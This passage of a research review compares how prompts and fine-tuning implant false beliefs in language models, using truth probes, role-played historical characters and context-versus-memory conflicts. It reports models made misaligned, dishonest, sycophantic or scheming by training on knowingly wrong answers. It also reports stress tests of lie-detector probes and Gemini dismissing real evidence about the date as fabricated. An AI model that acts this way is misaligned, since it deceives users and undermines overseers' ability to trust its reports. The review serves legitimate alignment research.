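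Statements that started near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle. This is compatible with the finding that a strong prior resists SDF, because that finding concerns where a belief ends up rather than how far it moves. In the 8B model, for example, the cake claim rose by 0.38 and still finished below one half. Some of the pattern probably arises because extreme values have more room to move towards the middle than away from it.

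Training on falsehoods may weaken a model's distinction between true and false statements more generally. In the 8B model, the average gap in probability between plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue didn't change the gap, but fine-tuning on correct mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so the falsehood of the documents can't fully explain the drop. Sutradhar and Roger also found that their single-fact SDF models became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river, even though their scores on three standard tests of ability didn't fall.

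Other work found that implanted information had less effect on behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop study, used SDF to implant information about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour on practical tasks stayed the same. Fine-tuning on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions did affect behaviour on a practical task that measured gender bias.

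The apparent conflict with the smart-oven results may come from a difference in the tasks. Code for an oven needs a temperature, so a model that believes 450 °F is correct has an obvious place to use that number. Information about factory farming may change how a model describes the industry without determining what it should do in a particular task. The results of Slocum and colleagues may therefore hold mainly for claims that a task directly needs.

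### Is a prompted model wrong to back down?

One could object that a prompted model is right to abandon a false fact. A system prompt is a single source. The model has seen 350 °F in a vast number of recipes and 450 °F in one persuasive note, so returning to 350 °F when someone challenges the note is good judgment. In *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues start from the same premise about users, that a model should accept some of the beliefs they express and keep to its prior knowledge when they express others.

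The objection shows that belief depth can't be read as a measure of good reasoning, because a model that keeps citing a fictional economist after a warning about false training is reasoning worse than one that reconsiders. But Slocum and colleagues define depth as similarity to knowledge from original training, and the objection doesn't undermine their finding that prompted facts lack this similarity.

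They also conclude that the prompted model never changed its mind, which is harder to defend. Someone who follows a printed timetable until a guard says it is out of date did believe it until then. Telling a model to answer with what it "actually" believes rather than what it was taught comes close to telling it that it may ignore the prompt. The harm test would be better evidence of pretence, but the model that dropped the claim in that test had been explicitly told to pretend, and an ordinary persuasive prompt doesn't include that instruction.

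Facts that don't contradict anything the model knows could help settle this. If the model treats the prompt as testimony, it should keep asserting such a fact when vaguely challenged, because it has no better answer to return to. If it is playing along, it should drop the fact as soon as it is allowed to. The after-cutoff class is close to such a test, but the unmodified model already leaned towards the false versions, so a prompted model that kept them might only have been giving the answer it would have guessed anyway.

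The models' answers depended on where the context came from, which supports the testimony view. In a further experiment, the team presented the true or the false universe context as a system prompt, a remark from the user, or the result of a simulated web search. System prompts changed the models' answers least and search results changed them most. When a search returned the true account, even SDF models lost much of their implanted belief. The unmodified model moved about as far in the other direction when the search returned the false account. The main comparison used system prompts, the least persuasive of the three, so a false search result might have held up better in the debates than the false system prompt did.

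Stating a trained-in fact in context as well didn't reliably strengthen belief in it. When SDF models received a system prompt asserting the fact they had already learned, belief rose slightly for subtle and before-cutoff facts but fell significantly for egregious ones. An insistent prompt may lower belief by drawing attention to how odd the claim is.

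## Saying a fact and representing it as true

When someone questions a false fact, a model that was told the fact in its prompt tends to give it up, while a model trained on synthetic documents tends to keep it. This difference does not show that training in general changes what a model believes, because other kinds of training teach a model to state falsehoods fluently while still representing them as false.

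### Assertion without belief

People can say things they don't believe without lying. Suppose a teacher asks Robin to read "It is raining" from a worksheet, and Robin reads it and adds, "but I don't believe that." This isn't odd. The same words would be absurd if Robin were giving her own view of the weather, because asserting something means presenting yourself as believing it. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox.

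Language models make the same distinction when they judge other speakers. Zheng, Cao and colleagues found in *Assertion and Belief* (2026) that 12 models accepted such sentences about 40 percentage points more often when Robin was reading them aloud than when Robin was asserting them, or 53 points more often with reasoning on. The models' written reasoning suggests that they recalled the paradox as a known rule instead of working out what Robin believed. These results are therefore little evidence about whether a model's own statements are more like assertions or more like reading aloud.

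The type of training text probably matters a lot. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) presents a claim as a fact about the world, while dialogue fine-tuning trains the model on a character's replies. A model can predict Charles Darwin's replies well by learning to talk like him, without changing its own beliefs about physics. Text that openly calls for pretence is an extreme case, and Slocum and colleagues found that training on it didn't implant the pretended facts.

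Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a model trained to lie knows the truth. They use such models to test lie detectors, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives evidence that the models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

### Fifteen historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical people, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. If playing Darwin changes what the model represents as true, it should start to represent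 the false statements Darwin would have believed as truer than the ones he would have rejected.

The team induced the characters in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 question-and-answer pairs in the context gave facts about the character's life without naming the character.
- Dialogue fine-tuning used 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character.
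- Open Character Training started from a short constitution describing the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its own ordinary ones, and then to describe itself as the character would.

Both kinds of trained model also had the character's system prompt during testing, so their results show what training adds to a prompt.

For comparison, the team trained models on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The Llama 3.3 70B model trained this way gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time.

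The team scored statements with a truth probe, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They tested whether a model defends a claim by writing the claim into its previous reply and then asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They tested whether the model uses the claim by asking a follow-up question whose answer depends on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

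| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Dialogue fine-tuning produced convincing characters that passed 98% of identity checks but rarely defended their false beliefs when challenged. They defended statements that were true both then and now 65% of the time, so they weren't giving in to every objection. Often the model withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character. The characters' errors scored 0.43 on the probe's scale after fine-tuning, but they must have started at about 0.38, presumably because outdated science sounds fairly plausible.

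System prompts also produced the characters reliably, and the prompted characters defended their errors even less often than the fine-tuned ones did. Prompting lowered the probe scores of every category of statement, including plain truths, but it lowered the scores of the characters' own errors least. Its effect on the model's representations was therefore selective, although those errors still scored close to other falsehoods.

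Open Character Training made models defend the characters' errors and made them deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the unmodified model did. So even training on a character's replies and self-descriptions, without any documents stating the facts, can change more than how a model speaks.

The three numbers in the probe column measure different things. The +0.05 is how far the characters' errors rose after dialogue fine-tuning. The +0.12 is how much more those errors rose than the falsehoods the characters would have rejected. It comes from layer 30, where a probe trained on bare statements couldn't distinguish true statements from false ones in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe could, the gap was +0.20 for Open Character Training, and dialogue fine-tuning had no such effect. The +0.28 covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people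 responsible. The order in the table is therefore more reliable than the exact sizes. Even +0.28 is only about a quarter of the distance from an average falsehood to an average truth.

The misaligned models' behaviour is harder to interpret. Their 56% rate of defending falsehoods covers 13 categories of statement, and the rate was high in all of them, including simple controls such as "Paris is the capital of Germany". They defended true statements only 35% of the time, so they weren't simply defending every statement. But the probe scores for the controls hardly changed, so some of the 56% must be poor examples of belief, in which a model defended a claim that the probe still scored as false.

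The probe and the challenge agree somewhat better for the dialogue-trained characters. Sturgeon and colleagues compared them statement by statement and found that the defence rate rose from roughly 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27% for those one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21) but appeared in 14 of the 15 characters.

### A belief about oneself

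Dialogue training can have broader effects when the belief concerns the speaker. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. In each training set, all the reactions came from someone with the same belief about themselves, such as that they were incapable or lovable, but the reactions almost never named the belief.

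The team then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question had six possible replies, one for each of six beliefs, and the team counted the reply with the highest probability per token as the model's choice. On kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, such as how to explain an event or what to do next, the models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 16.7%. Training on neutral replies to the same events didn't have this effect.

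The training also affected answers to factual questions. Models trained to sound incapable were about three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know" as models trained to sound capable, on questions that both could answer correctly. The model has the knowledge but doesn't assert it, which is the reverse of the case of Darwin and the aether.

Presenting the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were Sam's thoughts and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Stating the belief in a prompt reproduced the changes in behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, so prompting and training mostly had the same effect here.

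A few hundred replies changed much more here than 300 replies in Darwin's voice did, probably in part because the model has no well-established fact about its own competence for the new belief to contradict, whereas the aether contradicts much of physics. The tests were also different. Wu and colleagues didn't use a truth probe or present the models with contrary evidence, so their "incapable" models might have dropped the belief as quickly as the fine-tuned Darwin model dropped the aether.

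### Training a model on answers it disbelieves

If a model can learn to state something without believing it, the mismatch may have side effects. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in *Knowingly Wrong* by training Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers to questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

They made the answers wrong by degrees:

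1. Instruct the model to answer each question incorrectly.
2. Have it rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time.
3. Have another model rate every answer from 1 (essentially correct) to 10 (nonsensical).
4. Sort the answers into five groups by rating and remove the instructions, leaving only questions and answers.
5. Train a separate copy of the model on each group, and another on correct answers.

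To the question of where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and a very wrong answer was that it was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

The researchers then asked the trained models unrelated open-ended questions and counted misaligned answers. Models trained on mathematics gave misaligned answers 4% of the time when the training errors were mildest and over 60% of the time when they were worst. In all four subjects, the more the original model disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned the trained model became, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. Scores on a general knowledge test barely fell, so the training hadn't simply made the models less capable.

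Developers are unlikely to train a model on wrong answers about everything, but they might update a single fact, so the team also changed one fact at a time. They kept 12 facts for which the original model clearly preferred the truth. In one false version, the UK voted to remain in the European Union in 2016, and in another, Germany's parliament rejected the law that legalised cannabis.

They taught each false fact in two ways. For the "instructed" version, they generated the training answers by telling the model to answer incorrectly based on a false claim and never acknowledge that the claim was false. For the "immersive" version, they described a coherent world in which the claim held and told the model that it knew this to be true. Both versions used the same kinds of question, such as whether EU phone roaming applies on a trip from London to Paris. The team again removed the prompts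 before training, so the two versions could differ only in how the answers were written.

To measure how much belief in the truth survived, they used a truth probe to score statements of the true and false versions and calculated

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average probe score for each version, and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. A large $m$ means the model still represents the true version as truer than the false one, and a negative $m$ means the reverse.

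Every trained model stated the false fact. Among those trained on the instructed version, misalignment rose with $m$ (the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other). The 0.96 excludes a false fact about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than its $m$ predicts. The immersive version made $m$ negative for most facts and produced less misalignment than the instructed version for 11 of the 12, though the difference was tiny for some.

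A developer couldn't easily have predicted this from the text. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a language model judging harm flagged at most 1.2%. A word-count classifier distinguished instructed from immersive answers with 89% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to about 60% on a fact it hadn't seen.

### Conflict or character

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misalignment arises because the model outputs one claim while representing a conflicting one as true. On this account, the immersive version causes less misalignment because it gives the model a world it can represent as true, which removes most of the conflict.

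Another explanation is that the training changed which character the model plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the Assistant keeps giving answers that the model can tell are false, the simplest character that fits those answers may be a careless or dishonest one, who would also behave badly in other situations. The model's disbelief matters in this explanation too, because it shows the model what kind of character gives these answers. But the explanation doesn't require a lasting conflict inside the model.

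The correlation with $m$ fits both explanations. A model instructed to give wrong answers may supply less convincing detail, leaving more belief in the truth, and may also sound more like a character who says whatever it is told. Surviving belief and misalignment would then rise together because both depend on the text. Three of the team's results fit this reading. Their measures of dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative scheming rose with the wrongness of the answers. The instructed answers scored higher on sycophancy than the immersive ones for all seven facts compared, though the team warns that this may only reflect how they worded the instructions. And even at the same level of surviving belief, the immersive version caused less misalignment, so something besides surviving belief must affect misalignment.

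The probe results also differ between the two experiments. With single facts, the most misaligned models were those whose probes still ranked the truth well above the falsehood. With wrong answers across a whole subject, the probe became less able to tell the trained kind of error from the truth as misalignment rose, but the models still favored the true answer in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe both as internal inconsistency, but the models' statements conflict with the probe's ranking in the first case and with their multiple-choice preferences in the second.

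Testing models fine-tuned to talk like historical characters would help distinguish the two explanations. A model fine-tuned to talk like Darwin also states things that its probe scores as mostly false. We would expect it to become misaligned under the conflict explanation, but not under the character explanation, because Darwin was sincere. Sturgeon and colleagues measured misalignment only in the models they had trained to be misaligned.

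A more direct test would be to take a misaligned model that says Remain won the referendum and train it on synthetic documents until it also represents this as true. If the conflict between what the model says and what it represents as true sustains the misalignment, the misalignment should fall more than after the same amount of training on unrelated documents. If the model has learned to play a dishonest character, the misalignment should mostly remain. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test training on synthetic documents, so nobody yet knows whether it avoids causing misalignment.

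### Why probes disagree about prompted claims

Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe still classified falsehoods as false when the model was given a character prompt. In earlier work by Slocum and colleagues, standard probes classified most facts stated in the prompt as true. Both teams used Llama 3.3 70B, so the difference can't be due to the choice of model.

One possible reason is that Sturgeon and colleagues put the statement in the user's message, while Slocum and colleagues put it in the model's own reply. A prompt that tells the model to be Darwin affects how the model should speak, and may have little effect on how it represents someone else's claim. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, add that it isn't clear the model would itself have made the statements in the user's message. They collected 8,916 answers that three models had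 given, either as the ordinary assistant or as characters such as a flat-earther. A probe trained on bare statements separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones with an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. When they trained the probe on the same statements placed in the model's replies, and read it at the end of the reply, the AUC was 0.90.

Placement may not be the whole explanation, though. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they scored statements by Slocum's method. However, the appendix they cite for this describes retraining the probe rather than moving the statement.

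Another difference is that Slocum's prompts contained arguments for the false fact, while Sturgeon's prompt only described who Darwin was and how he wrote. It gave no reason to believe in the aether, so a model could follow it perfectly while treating Darwin's physics as out of date.

But a context can change a probe's reading without offering evidence. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which the assistant praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Afterwards, the model's representations of answers about chakras had flipped, and false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The representations of answers to basic science questions did not flip. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun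 had almost no effect.

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representations flipped depending on which side was speaking. A change in belief would be unlikely to reverse at every turn, so Lampinen's team suggests that the representations follow the role the model is playing. This also fits the weak effect of the story, which puts the model in the role of an author, who doesn't have to believe the plot. The shift in representations was smaller in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in the 4-billion one, so tests on small models may miss it.

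Besides likelihood, a probe may track whether an answer follows instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this by asking questions such as 7 + 6 and telling the model to answer in square brackets, so that the correct answer, "(13)", broke the rule and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. Seven of eight existing probes did worse than chance. The eighth did well, but on two of the four other tests it tended to score false answers above true ones. The team then trained a new probe on data that included examples in which following the instructions meant answering falsely. On Llama 3.3 70B, it separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.98, even when both appeared under the same character's prompt. The model therefore still held information about the truth while playing a flat-earther, which supports Sturgeon's reading of role-play. This result doesn't settle Slocum's case,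 because a prompt that argues for a claim differs from one that assigns a role.

The choice between keeping one probe and retraining it for each condition can matter just as much. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the truth and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. With rivals they are opposites, which means that

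$$\text{AUC}_{\text{called for}} = 1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

A probe that scores far below chance at detecting the truth therefore scores equally far above chance at detecting the answer the game calls for, and its low score doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth. Jayabahu tried 14 system prompts on Llama 3.1 8B without changing its weights. With a probe retrained for each prompt, the AUC for the truth in rival conversations ranged from 0.08 to 1.00. A single fixed probe, trained under a different prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.00 on all 14. However, the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything like a belief.

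A fixed probe suits prompting because prompts don't change the model's weights. It is less clearly suitable after training, which can change how the model encodes truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a raw model into a chat assistant substantially reorganises these representations. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore kept the original probe for prompted characters and retrained it for trained ones, so their comparison between prompting and training also compares different probes.

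The choice of probe and scale makes a large difference for Open Character Training. At layer 56, the gap between the characters' errors and other falsehoods was +0.20 with a retrained probe and +0.04 with the original one. Keeping the original probe's direction and resetting only the 0 and 1 points of its scale to suit the trained model gave a gap of +0.39. For the misaligned models, using the original probe and scale instead increased the effect on statements denying historical atrocities, from +0.29 to +0.48.

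## When the context contradicts what was trained in

Most experiments so far compare separate copies of a model, one told a claim in its prompt and another trained on it. Another question is which source a single model follows when its context and weights disagree. For example, an ordinary model that learned in training that the oven should be at 350 °F might read a recipe that calls for 450 °F.

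A model can adopt a claim from its context without giving up what it learned in training. Even if it adopts 450 °F from every recipe it reads, it will say 350 °F again in the next conversation, when the recipe is absent, while a copy trained on the 450 °F claim will still say 450 °F.

### Whose answer the model gives

To set up a conflict, researchers ask the model a question with no passage and record its answer. They then ask the same question after a passage that gives a different answer, and count how often the model gives the passage's answer, its earlier answer, or neither.

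Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, count an answer as the model's own only if the model gives it under every wording they try and rejects the alternatives. A model can give an answer once by luck, and a single yes-or-no question wouldn't be enough because chat models tend to agree with whatever the user asserts.

Results from such experiments have differed a lot. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites one study in which models ignored the passage about 47% of the time and another in which they followed it about 96% of the time. The paper argues that researchers have been mixing up three situations, or regimes:

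- **Single-source updating.** The model sees one document and a question, and nothing brings up its trained answer. The quality of the document matters most.
- **Competitive integration.** The trained answer and the document are both explicitly in play, for example because the model has just given its answer. What matters most is how often the model met the fact in training.
- **Task-appropriate selection.** The instructions say which source to use, and this largely decides the result.

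Both older studies belong to the first regime. One swapped a name in an existing passage, leaving details that still fit the original name, while the other used fluent new text.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. The "document" was one sentence naming the wrong person. In the competitive version, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user said that a new source disagreed. For the third regime, 100 questions came with an instruction to use only the document or only the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

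| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Same, best-known third of subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, every model did so essentially every time. The last column apparently leaves out replies that gave neither answer. Counting those replies as not following the instruction, as in the other columns, lowers its figures to about 5% for Claude and 63% for DeepSeek.

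To measure the effect of fame in the competitive version, Jeripity Venkata fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \beta\log(v+1),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model adopts the document's answer and $v$ is the number of monthly Wikipedia views of the subject. The estimates of $\beta$ ran from −0.38 to −0.50, so each one-unit rise in the logarithm cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%. For Gemini the effect was fragile and disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

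Not knowing the answers can't be the main reason the models followed the document. In another version, the user reminded the model of its earlier answer in the same message as the document, and GPT-5.5 still adopted the document's answer on 98.2% of the questions it had got right unaided. Ignorance could explain some cases, since without any document GPT-5.5 was right on only 62% of the questions and DeepSeek on 40%.

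The drop from about 98.2% to 84.0% occurred only when the model's answer was its own turn in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the structure of the conversation, but that version was also the only one in which the user announced a disagreement, and a model might check a document more carefully after that warning.

### What tips the balance

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question about the same fact. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. This supports the three-regime paper's claim about document quality, which that paper based on older studies.

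Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Smaller ones often followed the context because they had no memorised answer, and some couldn't name the author of a single book in the test even without a conflict. False statements changed answers about well-known countries less often than answers about obscure ones in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Training after pretraining had no consistent effect, making one family of models rely more on memory and another less.

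The wording of the prompt mattered most. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt ended with a plain question, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", even though the false statement was still there. This is probably because "of course" usually introduces something everyone knows. These models were continuing raw text rather than answering in a chat, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, testing a single prompt format isn't enough to measure how much a model relies on its context in general.

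A model can also have more trouble ignoring a passage that contradicts its knowledge when the passage is plausible. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that believes debris from an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was an implausible contradiction and 33.7% when it was a plausible one.

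In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, GPT-5.5 almost never followed the document under a similar instruction. Much of the difference from Sun and colleagues' results probably comes from the test material. Jeripity Venkata used a bare sentence and warned that it might contain errors, whereas Sun and colleagues used realistic passages about questions with more than one defensible answer. Good evidence for the other answer is some reason for a model to switch, even when it is instructed not to.

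Trained-in knowledge can also interfere with a model's use of the context. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower for implausible passages than for passages that agreed with what it had learned in training. Copying a sentence from the passage was the only task that the conflict barely affected.

Models presumably pick up these habits from their training text. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* describes controlled experiments with synthetic text, in which models kept trained facts they were confident about and deferred to the context on unfamiliar ones. They balanced the two sources only if the training text had three properties usually considered flaws: repeated information within documents, moderate inconsistency within documents, and far more coverage of some facts than others. This makes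 sense for a model that learns by predicting the next token, because repetition rewards copying from the context, contradictions make copying unreliable, and uneven coverage lets the model memorise some facts but leaves it to find others in the context.

### The same document in the weights and in the context

A developer can also train a fact into a model and state it in the context. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had a model rewrite each passage and write three question-answer pairs about it, then trained a tiny adapter (rank 2) on the results. They compared the model's performance with no passage, with the adapter alone, with the passage in the context, and with both.

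On questions about 2025 news that the models couldn't have known, Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.8% correctly with neither the adapter nor the passage in context, 20.3% with the adapter alone, 69.8% with the passage alone and 77.2% with both. The team also replaced the real names in 900 passages with plausible but false ones and counted the answers that matched the false passage. In all three models tested, the adapter and passage together produced the most such answers, followed by the passage alone and then the adapter alone.

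The contextual shadowing that Park, Zhang and Tanaka found may explain why the adapter stored so little, since Tang's training examples also contained the passage, followed by a question and its answer. But training this way also gives the model practice at answering from the passage when it is present, which is what the combined condition tests. This could explain why training helped Tang's model use its context, whereas Park's team, which trained without the news in context, often found that training did harm.

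Tang and colleagues partly checked for this by training one general adapter on question-answer examples from many passages. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with the passage in context from 67.3% to 73.0%. The passage's own adapter raised it to 80.7%. So practice seems to account for part of the gain, and information about the specific passage for the rest. With a smaller model and another dataset, however, the general adapter helped more.

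### Deferring to a source without revising a belief

Tang and colleagues call the combined model the most faithful to the passage. In the test with altered names, the passage was false, so this model was also the one most often wrong about the world. A model that gives a passage's answer is following a source, which can be right or wrong for the task but doesn't show that the model has revised what it learned in training.

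The reasoning that models write down is evidence that trained knowledge stays available. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a document that called Tsutomu Seki a politician. In two conversations, Claude recalled that Seki is a Japanese amateur astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya–Seki and teaches guitar. In one, the user presented the document as a source they had found, and Claude went along with the claim, suggesting there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. In the other, the user told Claude to rely on its own knowledge, and it rejected the claim.

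Eight models produced a total of 71 such pairs of opposite answers. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 when the two answers agreed and 0.14 for unrelated questions. The score mostly reflects whether two texts discuss the same things, so it could miss a small but decisive difference in the argument. GPT-4o was an exception, citing specific facts in one conversation and saying it had no specific knowledge in the other.

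Researchers can also change which source a model follows without touching the passage. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, averaged a model's activations at the last token of many questions, with and without a contradicting passage, and used the difference as a direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar h_{\text{question alone}} - \bar h_{\text{with passage}}).$$

Adding this vector at one layer, with the passage still in the context, made Gemma 2 9B give the memorised answer 80.9% of the time, up from 32.8%. Subtracting it made the model give the passage's answer 65.4% of the time, up from 52.6%. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) had already found a similar one-dimensional control using fine-tuned models, and it also worked in models without that fine-tuning.

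The vector in the formula is the difference between having a passage and not having one, so adding it might just hide the passage from later layers. Two results count somewhat against this. Directions built from irrelevant or agreeing passages worked less well, and pushing towards the context also helped models use long chat histories and follow explicit rules. Lou and colleagues therefore interpret the direction as a general preference for information in the prompt. If they're right, a model can switch between the prompt and its training while both answers remain available to it.

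A model can defer to a source and also believe it. What the model should do depends on the kind of text it is reading, and so does what we can infer about its beliefs from its answer.

Fouilhé and colleagues use the example of a model that learned that Argentina are the football world champions, which stopped being true when Spain beat them in the 2026 final. The model should accept a prompt that reports the new result, and it can do so without revising anything it learned about 2022. It only has to recognise that what it learned was true as of a particular date. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context is least able to update facts that change often. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but tested facts such as who directed a film, which don't change after its release.

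Models can get the current date wrong and resist correction. Storyboard18 reported that Google's Gemini 3 told the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in November 2025 that it was still 2024. When he showed it news articles and screenshots, it called them fabricated. It accepted the date only after he switched on its search tool. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that search results influenced models more than system prompts or users' remarks did. Gemini had some reason to doubt the screenshots, because a user can fake them, but it had no good reason to be confident that it was 2024, since people nearly always use a model after its training data ends.

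If a story makes London the capital of France, a model should say London when asked about the story and Paris when asked about the world, so answering "London" inside the story is not evidence of belief. In the closest experiment, Du and colleagues expressed the same false claims in 19 ways to 18 models and then asked whether each claim was true. Counterfactuals, such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France", were among the least persuasive, as were reports of what somebody's brother believes. A competent reader would respond the same way, because neither sentence asserts that London is the capital. But commands to remember the claim, a formal tone and the tone people use with small children also persuaded models more easily, although none of these is evidence for the claim.

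**A false textbook.** Suppose a physics text teaches that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time. A student asked what the text says should apply that formula, and a student asked about a real object should not. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested this with 3,500 problems in which a user presents a home-made theory, gives worked examples and then asks a question about reality. In one, a 4 kg object speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds, and the user wants its actual average net force. The user's formula gives

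$$\frac{4 \times 18}{3} = 24\ \text{N}, \qquad \text{but the correct answer is} \qquad 4 \times \frac{18-12}{3} = 8\ \text{N}.$$

Among answers that matched one of the two, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were correct, compared with 14% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Four other 2026 models fell in between.

These models' wrong answers seem to come mainly from continuing a numerical pattern in the worked examples, and not necessarily from accepting the theory. In a set of Qwen3 models, removing the examples raised the share of correct answers by about 30 percentage points, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by less than 8.

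Some training methods strengthen this habit. Symbol Tuning, for instance, replaces meaningful labels in a prompt's examples with arbitrary symbols, so a model must work out the rule from the examples. It made Qwen3-8B better at ordinary tasks of this kind but cut its accuracy on the misleading problems from 23.1% to 8.1%. It had little effect on Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B.

Li and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of prompts, some with a rule that applied to the question and others with one that didn't, always rewarding the correct answer. On the measure where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55%, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 20.5% to 43.3%. Both Llama and Qwen3-4B got better at learning valid rules from examples, but Qwen3-4B still followed false rules about as often as before.

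## Whether one route can be made to do the work of another

Turning a prompt into a change to the weights, or getting the effects of training from a prompt, would save a lot of work. A developer who sends the same long system prompt with every question would rather build its effects into the weights. A researcher who wants to test a model under a hundred different false beliefs would rather state each one in a prompt than run synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) a hundred times. One theorem seems to make the conversion unnecessary, because on its face it implies that a prompt already is a change to the weights.

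### A prompt as a change to the weights

Let $a$ be the vector that attention passes to a layer's small neural network when the model sees only the current token $x$, and $a_c$ the vector when it also sees a context $c$. The network begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the layer gives the same output for $x$ without the context if $W$ changes by

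$$\Delta W_x = \frac{W(a_c - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

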